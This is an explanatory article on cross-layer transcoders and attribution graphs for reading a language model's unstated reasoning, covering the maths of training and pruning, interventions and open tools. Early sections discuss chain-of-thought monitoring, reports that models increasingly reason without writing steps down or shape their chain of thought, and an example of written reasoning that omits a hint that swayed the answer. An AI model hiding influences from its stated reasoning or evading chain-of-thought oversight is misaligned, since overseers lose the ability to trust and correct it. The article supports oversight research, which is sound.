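# Reading Unverbalised Model Reasoning with Cross-Layer Transcoders and Attribution Graphs

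## What a language model computes without saying so

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given "The author of *Dracula* came from the city of", a capable model continues with "Dublin". A person would first recall that Bram Stoker wrote *Dracula*, though his name appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The model may also identify Stoker as an intermediate step, or it may associate *Dracula* directly with Dublin because the two words often appeared together in its training text. The output is the same either way, so finding out which happened requires looking inside the network.

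Unverbalised reasoning is intermediate computation that affects a model's output but that the model does not state in its answer or its visible reasoning. A network might represent Stoker internally without using that representation to reach Dublin, in which case it would not count. The usual check is to alter the suspected step inside the network and see whether the answer changes with it. "Reasoning" is a loose term here and does not imply awareness or intent to conceal anything. Nearly everything a network computes goes unstated, including grammar, so the cases worth attention are those where a person checking the answer would have wanted to know about the step.

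In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic introduced two methods for recovering these unstated steps. Cross-layer transcoders replace part of the network with a copy that is easier to read, and attribution graphs trace cause and effect inside that copy for a single prompt.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first converts each token into a vector, which in a large model is a list of several thousand numbers. It then keeps one such vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and all the layers' outputs.

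Two types of layer alternate. An attention layer moves information between positions. For each position it computes a set of weights over that position and the ones before it (the attention pattern), then gathers information from those positions in proportion to the weights. An MLP layer, short for multilayer perceptron, processes each position separately. Leaving aside a rescaling step, it computes

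MLP(x) = W_out · σ(W_in · x)

where x is the residual vector, W_in and W_out are matrices of learned weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number by itself. The numbers that come out of σ are the activities of the layer's neurons. The residual stream then continues as x + MLP(x).

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, called an output logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. The software uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass and produces one token.

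The model could complete the Stoker step in one forward pass. An early MLP layer would add a vector representing Stoker at the position of "Dracula", and attention would carry that information to the last position, where x also contains the request for a city. A later MLP layer would use both to add a vector that raises the logit for "Dublin".

### Where steps go unstated

The number of layers in a language model limits how many steps that each depend on the previous one can fit in a single forward pass, because each layer can only build on what earlier layers produced. A chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before or with its answer, gets around this limit because each written token becomes input that the next pass can build on.

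A model can also carry unstated reasoning steps across tokens. Attention lets later positions use what the network computed at earlier ones, and those computations may have little to do with the tokens at those positions. Researchers test the extreme case by replacing the chain of thought with filler, such as a row of dots. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), filler let transformers solve two algorithmic tasks that they could not solve when answering immediately, but only after they were trained specifically to use it. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, commercial models of the period, did no better with the dots than without them.

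*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that filler makes newer large pretrained models more accurate, even though nobody had trained them to use it. This held across a range of tasks, models and types of filler. Accuracy rises as the filler gets longer, levels off, and starts to fall when the filler is very long. The researchers also transplanted the stored attention data at the filler positions, and found that its content was specific to each example and had a causal effect. This is evidence that the extra positions don't just help in some generic way, such as by giving surplus attention a harmless place to go.

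Filler does not lift the depth limit, though, because a dot carries no result back to the bottom of the network. More dots allow more parallel computation but not a longer sequence of dependent steps. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* argues formally that filler, unlike written reasoning, should not let a transformer solve problems outside TC⁰, roughly the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can handle.

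A chain of thought can also read like a full account yet omit considerations that affected the answer. Suppose a prompt mentions in passing that a professor favours answer C, and the model picks C after half a page of algebra that never mentions the professor. If the remark swayed the answer, the text left out something that mattered, whether the influence occurred within one forward pass or over hundreds of tokens. This is the most difficult case for a reader because the text looks informative, unlike a row of dots.

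### Models need the written steps less

Developers have come to rely on the chain of thought for oversight, in which a second model or a person reads the reasoning and looks for signs of trouble. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a useful but fragile opportunity. They argued in part that a model has to write down its steps when a task is hard enough, because it cannot otherwise fit them all into its forward passes. How hard the task must be is an empirical question, and the threshold has changed.

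The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, including their need to write out their working. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and competition mathematics is a narrow sample of what people use models for, but it is hard to attribute a nearly sevenfold rise to imprecise estimates. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill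 and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties they track are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

The best evidence on causes comes from OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and others. The team studied two proxies for monitorability: how well a model performs without a chain of thought, and how far it can control what its chain of thought contains. Performance without a chain of thought improved with some architecture changes and with lower perplexity in the base model, meaning that the model predicts ordinary text better before any further training. Pretraining aims to improve text prediction, so it can produce a model that reasons silently even if nobody intends it to. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

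Both measures are imperfect proxies, as the paper acknowledges, because a model that doesn't need to write out its steps may still do so truthfully. The paper still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they scale.

Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes a recent, disputed architectural change at OpenAI that lets models compute for longer before each token of the chain of thought. The change seems to make models more capable and may make their reasoning less transparent. If a model has to write its steps down because its depth is limited, more computation per token makes this less necessary.

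OpenAI mentions a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as another possible source of monitorability, but a single activation rarely means anything by itself.

### Neurons, superposition and features

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are common in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., Anthropic, 2023) describes one in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Knowing that such a neuron fired tells a researcher very little about what the model was doing.

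The leading explanation is superposition. An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network that stores each concept as a direction and allows some overlap can therefore hold far more concepts than it has neurons. Overlapping concepts interfere when they are active together, but most concepts are absent from most text (few sentences involve *Dracula*), so interference is rare enough to be worth the extra capacity.

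Nelson Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), observed this in tiny networks that had to reproduce more inputs than they had dimensions. When many inputs were often active at once, the networks represented only the most important ones. As the inputs became sparser, the networks came to represent more of them than they had dimensions.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to unpack them again. A researcher collects many activation vectors x from one point in the model and trains a small network on them:

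f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and f is usually much longer than x. Training pushes the reconstruction x̂ towards x and penalises the sum of the entries of f, so only a few entries are above zero for any given x. Each entry is a feature, meaning a unit in a trained dictionary that is active on few inputs and often matches a concept people can name. Bricken's team decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features this way, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

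The definition includes "often" because the training objective rewards accuracy and sparsity, not meaning. People name each feature afterwards, mostly by looking at passages where it is active, and the name can be too broad or wrong.

### From autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder approximately reconstructs its input x, so it describes what the network represents at one point. A researcher with one autoencoder before an MLP layer and another after it might find a Stoker feature active before the layer and a Dublin feature active after it, and still not know whether the first produced the second. The layer contains thousands of polysemantic neurons, and because its activation function σ is nonlinear, the effect of one input feature depends on which others are active. Derivatives can estimate that effect for one prompt, but the estimate may not hold for another.

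A transcoder has the same two-matrix structure and a different target. It receives the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output, by minimising

|MLP(x) − TC(x)|² + λ · Σ f_i

where TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction and λ sets how heavily training penalises activity. It describes a computation, since each feature is now a small piece of mechanism. One row of W_enc, call it e, fixes which inputs switch the feature on. One column of W_dec, call it d, fixes what the feature adds to the residual stream. Because the residual stream is a sum, the direct contribution of feature i in an early layer to the input of feature j in a later layer, at the same position and again ignoring the rescaling, is

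f_i · (d_i · e_j)

The part in brackets depends only on the weights, so only f_i changes from prompt to prompt. A researcher can therefore list the features that can contribute to the Dublin feature, then see which of them did so on a given prompt.

Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda described this approach in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) and tested it on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. Their transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, on how readable people found the features, and on how well the model still predicted text when either was substituted into it. They also used transcoders to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where a sensible ending is a number above 37. Each of these transcoders imitated one MLP layer, whereas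 a feature in Anthropic's cross-layer version can also write to later layers.

### Two senses of faithfulness

A transcoder learns to match the original model's outputs, but it may compute them differently. For example, a program that multiplies by repeated addition and one that looks up answers in a table give the same results for every number in the table. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the replacement model (the original model with its MLP layers swapped for transcoder features) uses the same mechanisms as the original. Chain-of-thought faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer.

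The literature often uses "faithfulness" for both chain-of-thought faithfulness (whether the stated reasoning matches the model's computation) and mechanistic faithfulness (whether the replacement model computes the same way as the original). This is confusing because a judgment about the first may depend on the second. Suppose a model's chain of thought describes carrying a one, but an attribution graph for the same prompt contains no such step. The chain of thought may be misreporting the computation, or the replacement model may be doing the sum differently from the original. Researchers have to rule out the second explanation before concluding that the model misreported its reasoning.

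## How the transcoder and the graph are built

How researchers build a replacement model affects whether it works the way the original does. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step procedure. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) once for each language model, which can take thousands of GPU-hours. They can then draw an attribution graph for any short prompt with little extra computation. One test prompt was "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which an 18-layer research model completes with "basketball" at 65% confidence.

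### A transcoder that spans layers

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) covers a single MLP layer, so covering a whole model takes one for each MLP layer. The resulting graphs tend to be repetitive. In many models the residual stream vector grows longer from layer to layer, and the rescaling step before each layer divides by that length, so older information fades unless later layers write it again. A set of PLTs has a separate feature for each rewriting. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contained a path of length seven made up of only Copenhagen features.

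A CLT can represent all of this with a single feature that writes to many layers. Its encoder works like that of an ordinary transcoder. At layer ℓ it computes

f^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ · x^ℓ)

where x^ℓ is the residual vector that enters the MLP layer, W_enc^ℓ is the encoder matrix for that layer, and f^ℓ lists the activities of the layer's features. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold θ and otherwise sets it to zero. Training learns a separate θ for each feature. ReLU is the special case where θ is zero, so a feature that receives a little stray input stays slightly active. With JumpReLU, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, point out, whether a feature is active becomes more separate from how active it is.

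The decoder is where a CLT differs. Its reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(ℓ'→ℓ) · f^ℓ', summed over ℓ' = 1, …, ℓ

Each matrix W_dec^(ℓ'→ℓ) contains the vectors that the features of layer ℓ' add to the output of layer ℓ. A feature in layer 3 of an 18-layer model has 16 decoder vectors, which can all be different, one for each layer from 3 to 18. The sum includes layer ℓ itself because otherwise there would be no features to reconstruct the first MLP layer. In practice, some features write mainly to one or two layers, others write strongly all the way to the last layer, and most are somewhere in between.

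On the Copenhagen prompt, the CLT reduced the whole chain to features at layer 1. This makes the graph much easier to read but removes information. In the PLT graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other through later layers. If the original model does this too, the CLT graph omits it. A layer-3 feature that writes directly to layer 9 bypasses everything the original model did in between, so the shorter path may be less faithful to the model's mechanism.

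### The two training losses

Training runs ordinary text through the language model, whose own weights stay fixed, and adjusts the CLT to minimise the sum of two losses. The first is the reconstruction error, added up over layers:

L_MSE = Σ_ℓ |ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ|²

where y^ℓ is the true output of the MLP layer. The second penalises activity:

L_sparsity = λ · Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · |W_dec,i^ℓ| · f_i^ℓ)

Here i indexes the features of a layer, and the researchers choose λ and c. The function tanh is nearly linear near zero and levels off at 1. With c = 1 and a decoder of length 1, a feature with activity 0.1 adds about 0.1λ to the loss, one with activity 3 adds 0.995λ, and one with activity 30 adds only slightly more. The penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features. The simpler penalty λ · Σ f_i keeps growing with activity, so training tends to understate features that should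 be strongly active.

The term |W_dec,i^ℓ| is the norm of all the feature's decoder vectors concatenated. Without it, training could lower the penalty by halving a feature's activation and doubling its decoder vectors, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

Joining the vectors also keeps the sparsity penalty small when one feature writes to many layers. Suppose a feature with activity 1 writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers. The joined vector has length √9 = 3, so with c = 1 the feature adds tanh(3) ≈ 0.995 times λ to the penalty. Nine single-layer features writing the same vectors would add 9 · tanh(1) ≈ 6.9 times λ. The penalty therefore pushes training towards the single feature. This is useful when the nine features would only repeat each other, but it can also shorten a real chain of steps.

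Other choices also work. In a joint review from August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations compared several designs on GPT-2. JumpReLU did best for CLTs but needed careful tuning. ReLU and Top-K also performed well. Top-K keeps only the K largest activities and needs no sparsity penalty. Bad settings can leave many features dead, meaning they never activate.

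### Size and cost

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model current at the time. On an average token, 88 features were active in the largest CLT for the 18-layer model and 235 in the largest for Haiku, or roughly one feature in 100,000. People can hope to read the result only because so few features are active.

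The decoders account for most of the memory and computation. For a model with L layers, a set of PLTs needs L decoder matrices and a CLT needs L(L + 1)/2. The 18-layer model has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLT spans 17 layers and has 153 decoder matrices, where PLTs would have 17. McDougall and colleagues note that memory and, in a straightforward implementation, computation grow with the square of the number of layers. Their code skips inactive features, so computation grows roughly linearly instead.

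*Circuit Tracing* estimates how much compute outside groups would need for two sizes of Gemma 2, an open-weight model family from Google, assuming Nvidia H100 processors run at half their theoretical speed. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report an actual run on Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which took 17 hours on a machine with eight H100s.

| Language model | CLT features | Training tokens | H100 hours |
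|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | about 3 billion | – |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | about 16 billion | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | about 210 (estimate) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | about 3,844 (estimate) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 1 million | 300 million | 136 |

On an eight-processor machine, the Gemma 2 2B run would take a little over a day and the 9B run about 20 days. A university group could afford either if the first attempt worked. Storage can be a bigger obstacle, because a CLT trains on all layers at once. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the activations of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model over a billion tokens would take up more than 130 terabytes. Researchers can compute activations during training instead of storing them, or compress the stored data. Draye and colleagues cut the stored data for their Llama run from about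 20 terabytes to about 4.

PLTs are simpler to train and have far fewer parameters for the same number of features. However, CLTs need fewer features to reach the same performance. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, CLTs matched PLTs on some measures and did better on others. All the later steps also work with PLTs, which many of the open graphs use.

### From replacement model to local replacement model

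In the replacement model, the CLT's reconstruction ŷ^ℓ replaces each MLP output, while the attention layers run as usual. Small errors build up quickly because an inexact output at layer 2 changes the input to layer 3, and the CLT soon receives vectors unlike those in its training data. Even with the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model predicts the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts.

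To study a prompt, researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which is valid only for that prompt. They run the original model once, record its internal values, and make two further changes to the replacement model.

1. At every layer and token position they add an error term, ε^ℓ = y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ, which is whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct there.
2. They fix the attention patterns, and the numbers by which the rescaling steps divide, at their recorded values.

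All activations and output logits now match the original exactly. The error terms guarantee this match regardless of the CLT's quality. If the CLT had learned nothing and always produced zero, ε^ℓ would equal the entire MLP output and the match would still be perfect. The CLT's quality depends on how much of the MLP output comes from its features rather than from the error terms.

Matching activations on one prompt also doesn't show how the model would respond if something changed. *Circuit Tracing* compares the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point but diverges from it elsewhere. Mechanistic faithfulness is about this response to changes, so researchers have to measure it separately.

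### Why freezing makes the effects linear

Fixing these values is meant to give each feature's contribution a definite size. If a quantity is the product of two inputs, each equal to 3, setting either one to zero removes the whole result, so each seems responsible for all of it. In a sum such as 4 + 1, each input's share is clear. Effects in a linear system add up in this way, and doubling a source's activity doubles its effect.

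A transformer departs from linearity in three places, and the local replacement model deals with each of them.

CLT features replace the neurons in the MLP layers. An active feature adds its activity times its decoder vectors to the residual stream, so its effect there is linear. The path from the residual stream into a feature is also linear up to the JumpReLU.

In the attention layers, the output of one attention head at position q is

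Σ_k α_qk · OV · v_k

where v_k is the rescaled residual vector at position k, α_qk is the attention weight from q to k, and OV is a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies. In the original model α_qk itself depends on the vectors. Once it is held at its recorded value, say 0.6, the head only multiplies each v_k by constants.

Rescaling divides a vector by a number computed from that same vector. With the number fixed, this too is multiplication by a constant.

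The only nonlinearity left is each feature's own JumpReLU, so a feature's preactivation (its value before JumpReLU) is an exact sum of contributions from earlier nodes. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to diffusion models, decomposes the preactivation for the same reason. It adds that the sum is informative even for an inactive feature, because it shows which sources kept the feature below its threshold.

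Because attention is frozen, the graph can show information moving from "Jordan" to the last word of the prompt, but not why the model attended to "Jordan".

### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of node:

- a token node for each token of the prompt
- a feature node for each active feature at each position, so a feature active on two tokens gives two nodes
- an error node for each layer and position
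- an output node for each likely next token

Token nodes and error nodes have no inputs. An error node can influence the answer, but the graph does not show what produced the node's value.

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

E(s→t) = f_s · w(s→t)

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d_s^ℓ · J^(ℓ→t) · e_t, summed over ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t

Here f_s is the source feature's activity, d_s^ℓ is the decoder vector it writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the target feature's encoder vector. The source is at layer ℓ_s and the target is at layer ℓ_t. The sum stops below ℓ_t because the target reads the residual stream before that layer's MLP output is added.

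The matrix J is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives. It gives the effect of a small change to the residual stream at the source's position and layer ℓ on the residual stream at the target's position and layer. The software computes J with stop-gradients, which are instructions to treat the attention patterns, the rescaling numbers and the outputs of the MLP layers as constants. Holding the MLP outputs constant makes the edge a direct effect, because any influence that passes through a third feature then appears as two separate edges.

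The virtual weight w(s→t) is how much one unit of source activity adds to the target's preactivation through the residual stream and attention heads alone. The edge weight is that amount times the source's actual activity. If two features are at the same position and attention contributes nothing, J is the identity matrix. With one decoder vector per feature, as in a PLT, the formula then becomes f_i · (d_i · e_j), the expression for ordinary transcoders. When attention contributes, J also includes the attention weight and OV matrix of each head on the path.

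As an invented example, suppose a Jordan feature has activity 2, the attention weight from the last position to the word "Jordan" is 0.5, and the vector that the head copies overlaps with the encoder of a basketball feature by 4. The edge from the Jordan feature to the basketball feature then has weight 2 × 0.5 × 4 = 4. A negative overlap would give a negative edge, meaning that the source suppresses the target. Ignoring bias terms, the edges into a feature add up to its preactivation.

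*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of whether models plan words in advance, describes the usual way to compute all the edges into a target at once. The software inserts the target's encoder vector at the target's input and runs one backward pass, the operation that computes derivatives during training. It then multiplies the result at each earlier node by that node's output vector to get the edge from that node to the target. The total computation therefore grows with the number of targets. In the study, which traced back from at most 7,500 features, building a graph took seconds for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and a minute or two for a 14-billion-parameter one.

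Output nodes work almost the same way. The study traces back from the most likely next tokens, using enough to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. For each token, it replaces the encoder vector with the vector that produces the token's logit, minus the average of these vectors over the vocabulary. An edge into "basketball" therefore measures support for that token relative to the average token.

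The core of this method predates CLTs. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* traced contributions backwards through PLT features by extending the strongest paths one step at a time, then merged the paths into a graph. *Circuit Tracing* adapted this to cross-layer features, added error nodes, and replaced the step-by-step selection with a calculation over the whole graph.

### Pruning

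Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges, most of which hardly affect the answer. Picking out the ones that do takes some care, because a node with a weak direct edge to the output can still matter if it strongly drives another node that affects the output.

The pruning algorithm handles this in a few steps. It first takes the absolute value of every edge, so suppression counts as much as support. It then divides the edges into each node by their total, so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix A, where the entry in row t and column s is the share of t's input that comes from s. The entries of A² are the corresponding shares along paths of two edges, those of A³ along paths of three, and so on. Adding them all up gives the influence matrix

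B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^-1 − I

where I is the identity matrix. The closed form is the matrix version of the geometric series. The series always ends, because edges only run from earlier layers to later ones and no path can loop back. The row of B for an output node then gives each node's total influence on that output. If there are several output nodes, the algorithm averages their rows, weighted by probability.

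Next the algorithm ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 80% of the total. It does the same for the remaining edges with a threshold of 98%. Each edge's score is its share of the target node's input multiplied by the target's influence on the output. This pruning typically leaves about one node in ten and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues say that the thresholds are arbitrary and that they chose them by hand to keep graphs readable. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, a node threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, the default of 80% left 55, and 70% left 27.

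### A worked example

The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic on the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The example graph has far fewer nodes than the real one: two token nodes ("Jordan" and "sport"), two features, one error node and one output.

| Target | Inputs before normalising | Inputs after normalising |
|---|---|---|
| "basketball" feature | Jordan 4, error 1 | Jordan 0.80, error 0.20 |
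| "say a sport" feature | sport 3, error 1 | sport 0.75, error 0.25 |
| output "basketball" | "basketball" feature 3, "say a sport" feature 2, Jordan 1 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 |

Jordan contributes 0.17 to the output through a direct edge and 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 through the "basketball" feature. The other two sources have only indirect paths.

- Jordan: 0.17 + 0.40 ≈ 0.57
- sport: 0.75 × 0.33 ≈ 0.25
- error: 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.33 ≈ 0.18

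These three totals are the entries in the output's row of B. They sum to 1 because every path leads back to a node without inputs. No path is longer than two edges, so A³ and higher powers are zero. Direct edges alone would have made Jordan seem half as important as the "say a sport" feature.

Pruning the graph also requires the influence of the two features, which is 0.50 for "basketball" and 0.33 for "say a sport". The five values add up to 1.83. Jordan accounts for 31% of that total, "basketball" for 27%, "say a sport" for 18%, sport for 14% and the error node for 10%. The first three make up 76% and the first four 90%, so the smallest set that reaches 80% is the first four nodes, and the error node is removed. The 98% threshold then removes no edges, because all the remaining ones are too important.

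Removing the error node makes the graph appear to explain more than it does. Renormalising the remaining edges would raise Jordan's influence to 0.67 and sport's to 0.33, as though the two words explained everything. When Lindsey and colleagues score a pruned graph, they avoid this by adding each removed node's contribution to the error node at the same layer and position, so the score still reflects what the displayed graph leaves out.

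An influence of 0.57 is useful for ranking nodes, but it doesn't mean that the probability of "basketball" would fall by 57% without Jordan. The calculation ignores signs and treats each feature's activity as if it could shrink smoothly to zero, whereas a real feature switches off at its threshold. An intervention is needed to find out what the model would do without Jordan.

### Labels and supernodes

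The features in a pruned graph are only numbered, so somebody has to name them. Researchers look at passages where a feature is strongly or weakly active and at the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. Features in early layers often respond to one word or a few related ones. Many features in late layers promote a particular token, and *Circuit Tracing* names these in the form "say X". Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to name. Software can suggest labels, but *Circuit Tracing* reports that human labels were generally more reliable.

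Human labels can be wrong too. While studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, the researchers first thought one feature represented sums ending in 5. It actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The text that followed in the example passages had misled them. They found the mistake because they could check the feature against all 10,000 possible additions. There is no complete list of cases for a concept like "harmful request", so similar mistakes about it would be harder to notice.

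Several features often play the same role on a given prompt. In one of the paper's examples, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. The acronym depends only on the word's first letter, and all three features feed the same later nodes. Researchers group such features into a supernode and treat it as one step. The edge between two supernodes is a weighted average of the input that each member of the target receives from the source's members. Target members that get most of their input from outside their own group have more weight.

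Once its features are grouped, the real Michael Jordan graph shows a short piece of unverbalised reasoning with two main routes. The first route determines what kind of word to produce. "Plays" and "sport" activate "sport" and "say a sport" features, which support basketball, football and other sports alike. The second route determines which sport to name. A group of features active on "Michael Jordan" activates features about basketball, which support "basketball" and suppress "football". The two groups also have some direct edges to the output.

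The second group is less uniform than its label suggests. It includes features for "Michael", a layer-1 feature for the full name, features for other celebrities, and features that respond to several unrelated things. One of the last kind is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". Including it is defensible because it plays the same role as the others on this prompt, but that is a researcher's judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate grouping with clustering and found no method that covered all the cases they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the manual work. In most published diagrams, though, the boxes are a researcher's interpretation, and another researcher might have drawn them differently.

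### Interventions and constrained patching

The graph describes the local replacement model, so its implications for the original model are hypotheses. Researchers test them by changing a feature's activity inside the original model. With a PLT, changing a feature's activity from 2 to −2 only requires adding −4 times its decoder vector to the output of the MLP layer that the PLT imitates.

A CLT feature writes to many layers, and adding its vectors at all of them can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and in the original model layer 2's output helps cause layer 3's output. Changing layer 2 will then also change layer 3, so adding the feature's layer-3 vector as well would double the effect. Over many layers, the excess could become large.

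The standard solution is constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs.
2. Choose a range of layers, and change the feature's contribution to the recorded output of each layer in the range.
3. Run the model again with those outputs held fixed up to the end of the range, and let the later layers compute their outputs normally.

Attention patterns stay at their recorded values, as in the graph. MLP layers within the range cannot respond to the change, which prevents double counting but makes the choice of range important. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" mostly act through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features at layer 13 and later. A range that extends past layer 13 would start to block the effect the researchers want to measure.

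Iterative patching instead recalculates the CLT's features layer by layer, so they can respond within the range. This captures more of the feature's effect, but each round of encoding and decoding adds error.

On the Michael Jordan prompt, suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" or the "sport" supernode greatly changed the logit for "basketball" but had comparatively little effect on the other supernode, as expected if the two influence the output through parallel routes. Suppressing the basketball features between "Michael Jordan" and the output also had a large effect.

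Ameisen and colleagues note that some parts of such a result are more informative than others. If the graph has an edge from a Jordan feature to a basketball feature, suppressing the first will lower the second almost automatically, because the experiment uses the same decoder vectors, encoder vectors and attention patterns that produced the edge. The real test comes after that first step, when researchers compare the effects predicted from the graph with what happens in layers they did not alter.

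Two other choices make positive results easier to get. First, the researchers usually set features to the negative of their original activity in these tests, because setting them to zero often changed the output too little. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, and that the rest keeps working when they switch the features off. They had to set the "say _A" supernode in the acronym example, which contains a single feature, to −5 times its original activity to see an effect. Second, they picked, for each supernode, the range of layers that suppressed the output most. Experiments of this kind are fairly good evidence that a step pushes the answer in the predicted direction, but poor evidence of how much it contributes.

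### Open tools

Anthropic has not released its CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and outsiders could not use it without the model's weights anyway, so public work relies on open-weight models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced the main library, circuit-tracer, which Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote as part of the company's fellowship programme. The library takes a prompt and an existing transcoder, computes and prunes the graph, opens it in a browser for labelling and grouping, and runs interventions. The paper *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports using the library on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The library saves memory by leaving most of the transcoder on disk until needed. It uses iterative patching by default, so its results are not directly comparable with those in *Circuit Tracing* unless the user switches to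 constrained patching.

The library can also trace back from targets other than a single token, such as the difference between two logits. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests tracing back from a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a whole action, such as refusing a request. This would help with hidden goals, which may influence a long answer without determining any single word.

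The choice of model depends on which transcoders exist. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, which describes a fork of the library, lists CLTs for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B. It lists only PLTs for Alibaba's Qwen 3 family and Google's Gemma 3 family, including Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Neuronpedia, a website run by the non-profit Decode Research, lets people generate and label graphs without installing anything. Users had created more than 7,000 graphs by August 2025. The site also supports interventions on Gemma 2 2B. In April 2026 it added graphs that break attention into interpretable parts, using transcoders and attention features from the research group OpenMOSS. According to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), these graphs also show which pairs of features led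 the model to attend from one position to another. These attention graphs are available for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

Researchers who want to train their own CLT can use CLT-Forge. It divides the features among several processors, compresses the stored activations, drafts labels automatically and passes the finished CLT to circuit-tracer to compute graphs. Researchers who don't want to train one can download Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025. It provides sparse autoencoders and PLTs for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but CLTs for only the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. The CLTs for each model come in two sizes, with about 256,000 or 512,000 features, and in versions for the base model and the instruction-tuned one.

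## How accurate the method is and what it leaves out

An attribution graph describes a copy of the model, so its accuracy depends on how closely the copy matches the original. Researchers can measure what the copy misses by comparing its outputs with the original's. Testing whether it uses the same mechanisms is harder, because they have to make the same change in both models and see whether both respond the same way. A graph also leaves some things out by design, however good the transcoder is.

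### How closely the copy matches the original

The 50% next-token agreement for the largest CLT on the 18-layer model comes from a fairly hard test. Ameisen and colleagues drew the prompts at random from ordinary text but kept only those where the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence. This removes easy cases that almost any copy would get right, such as the end of a stock phrase, so agreement on unfiltered text would probably be higher.

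Results depend heavily on the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but it used a different kind of transcoder and prompts from the tasks it studied, so the higher figure doesn't mean its copy is twice as good.

Reconstruction error is the squared difference between the true and reconstructed MLP outputs, scaled by the size or variance of the true outputs. Ameisen and colleagues measured an error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though Haiku's CLT had three times as many features.

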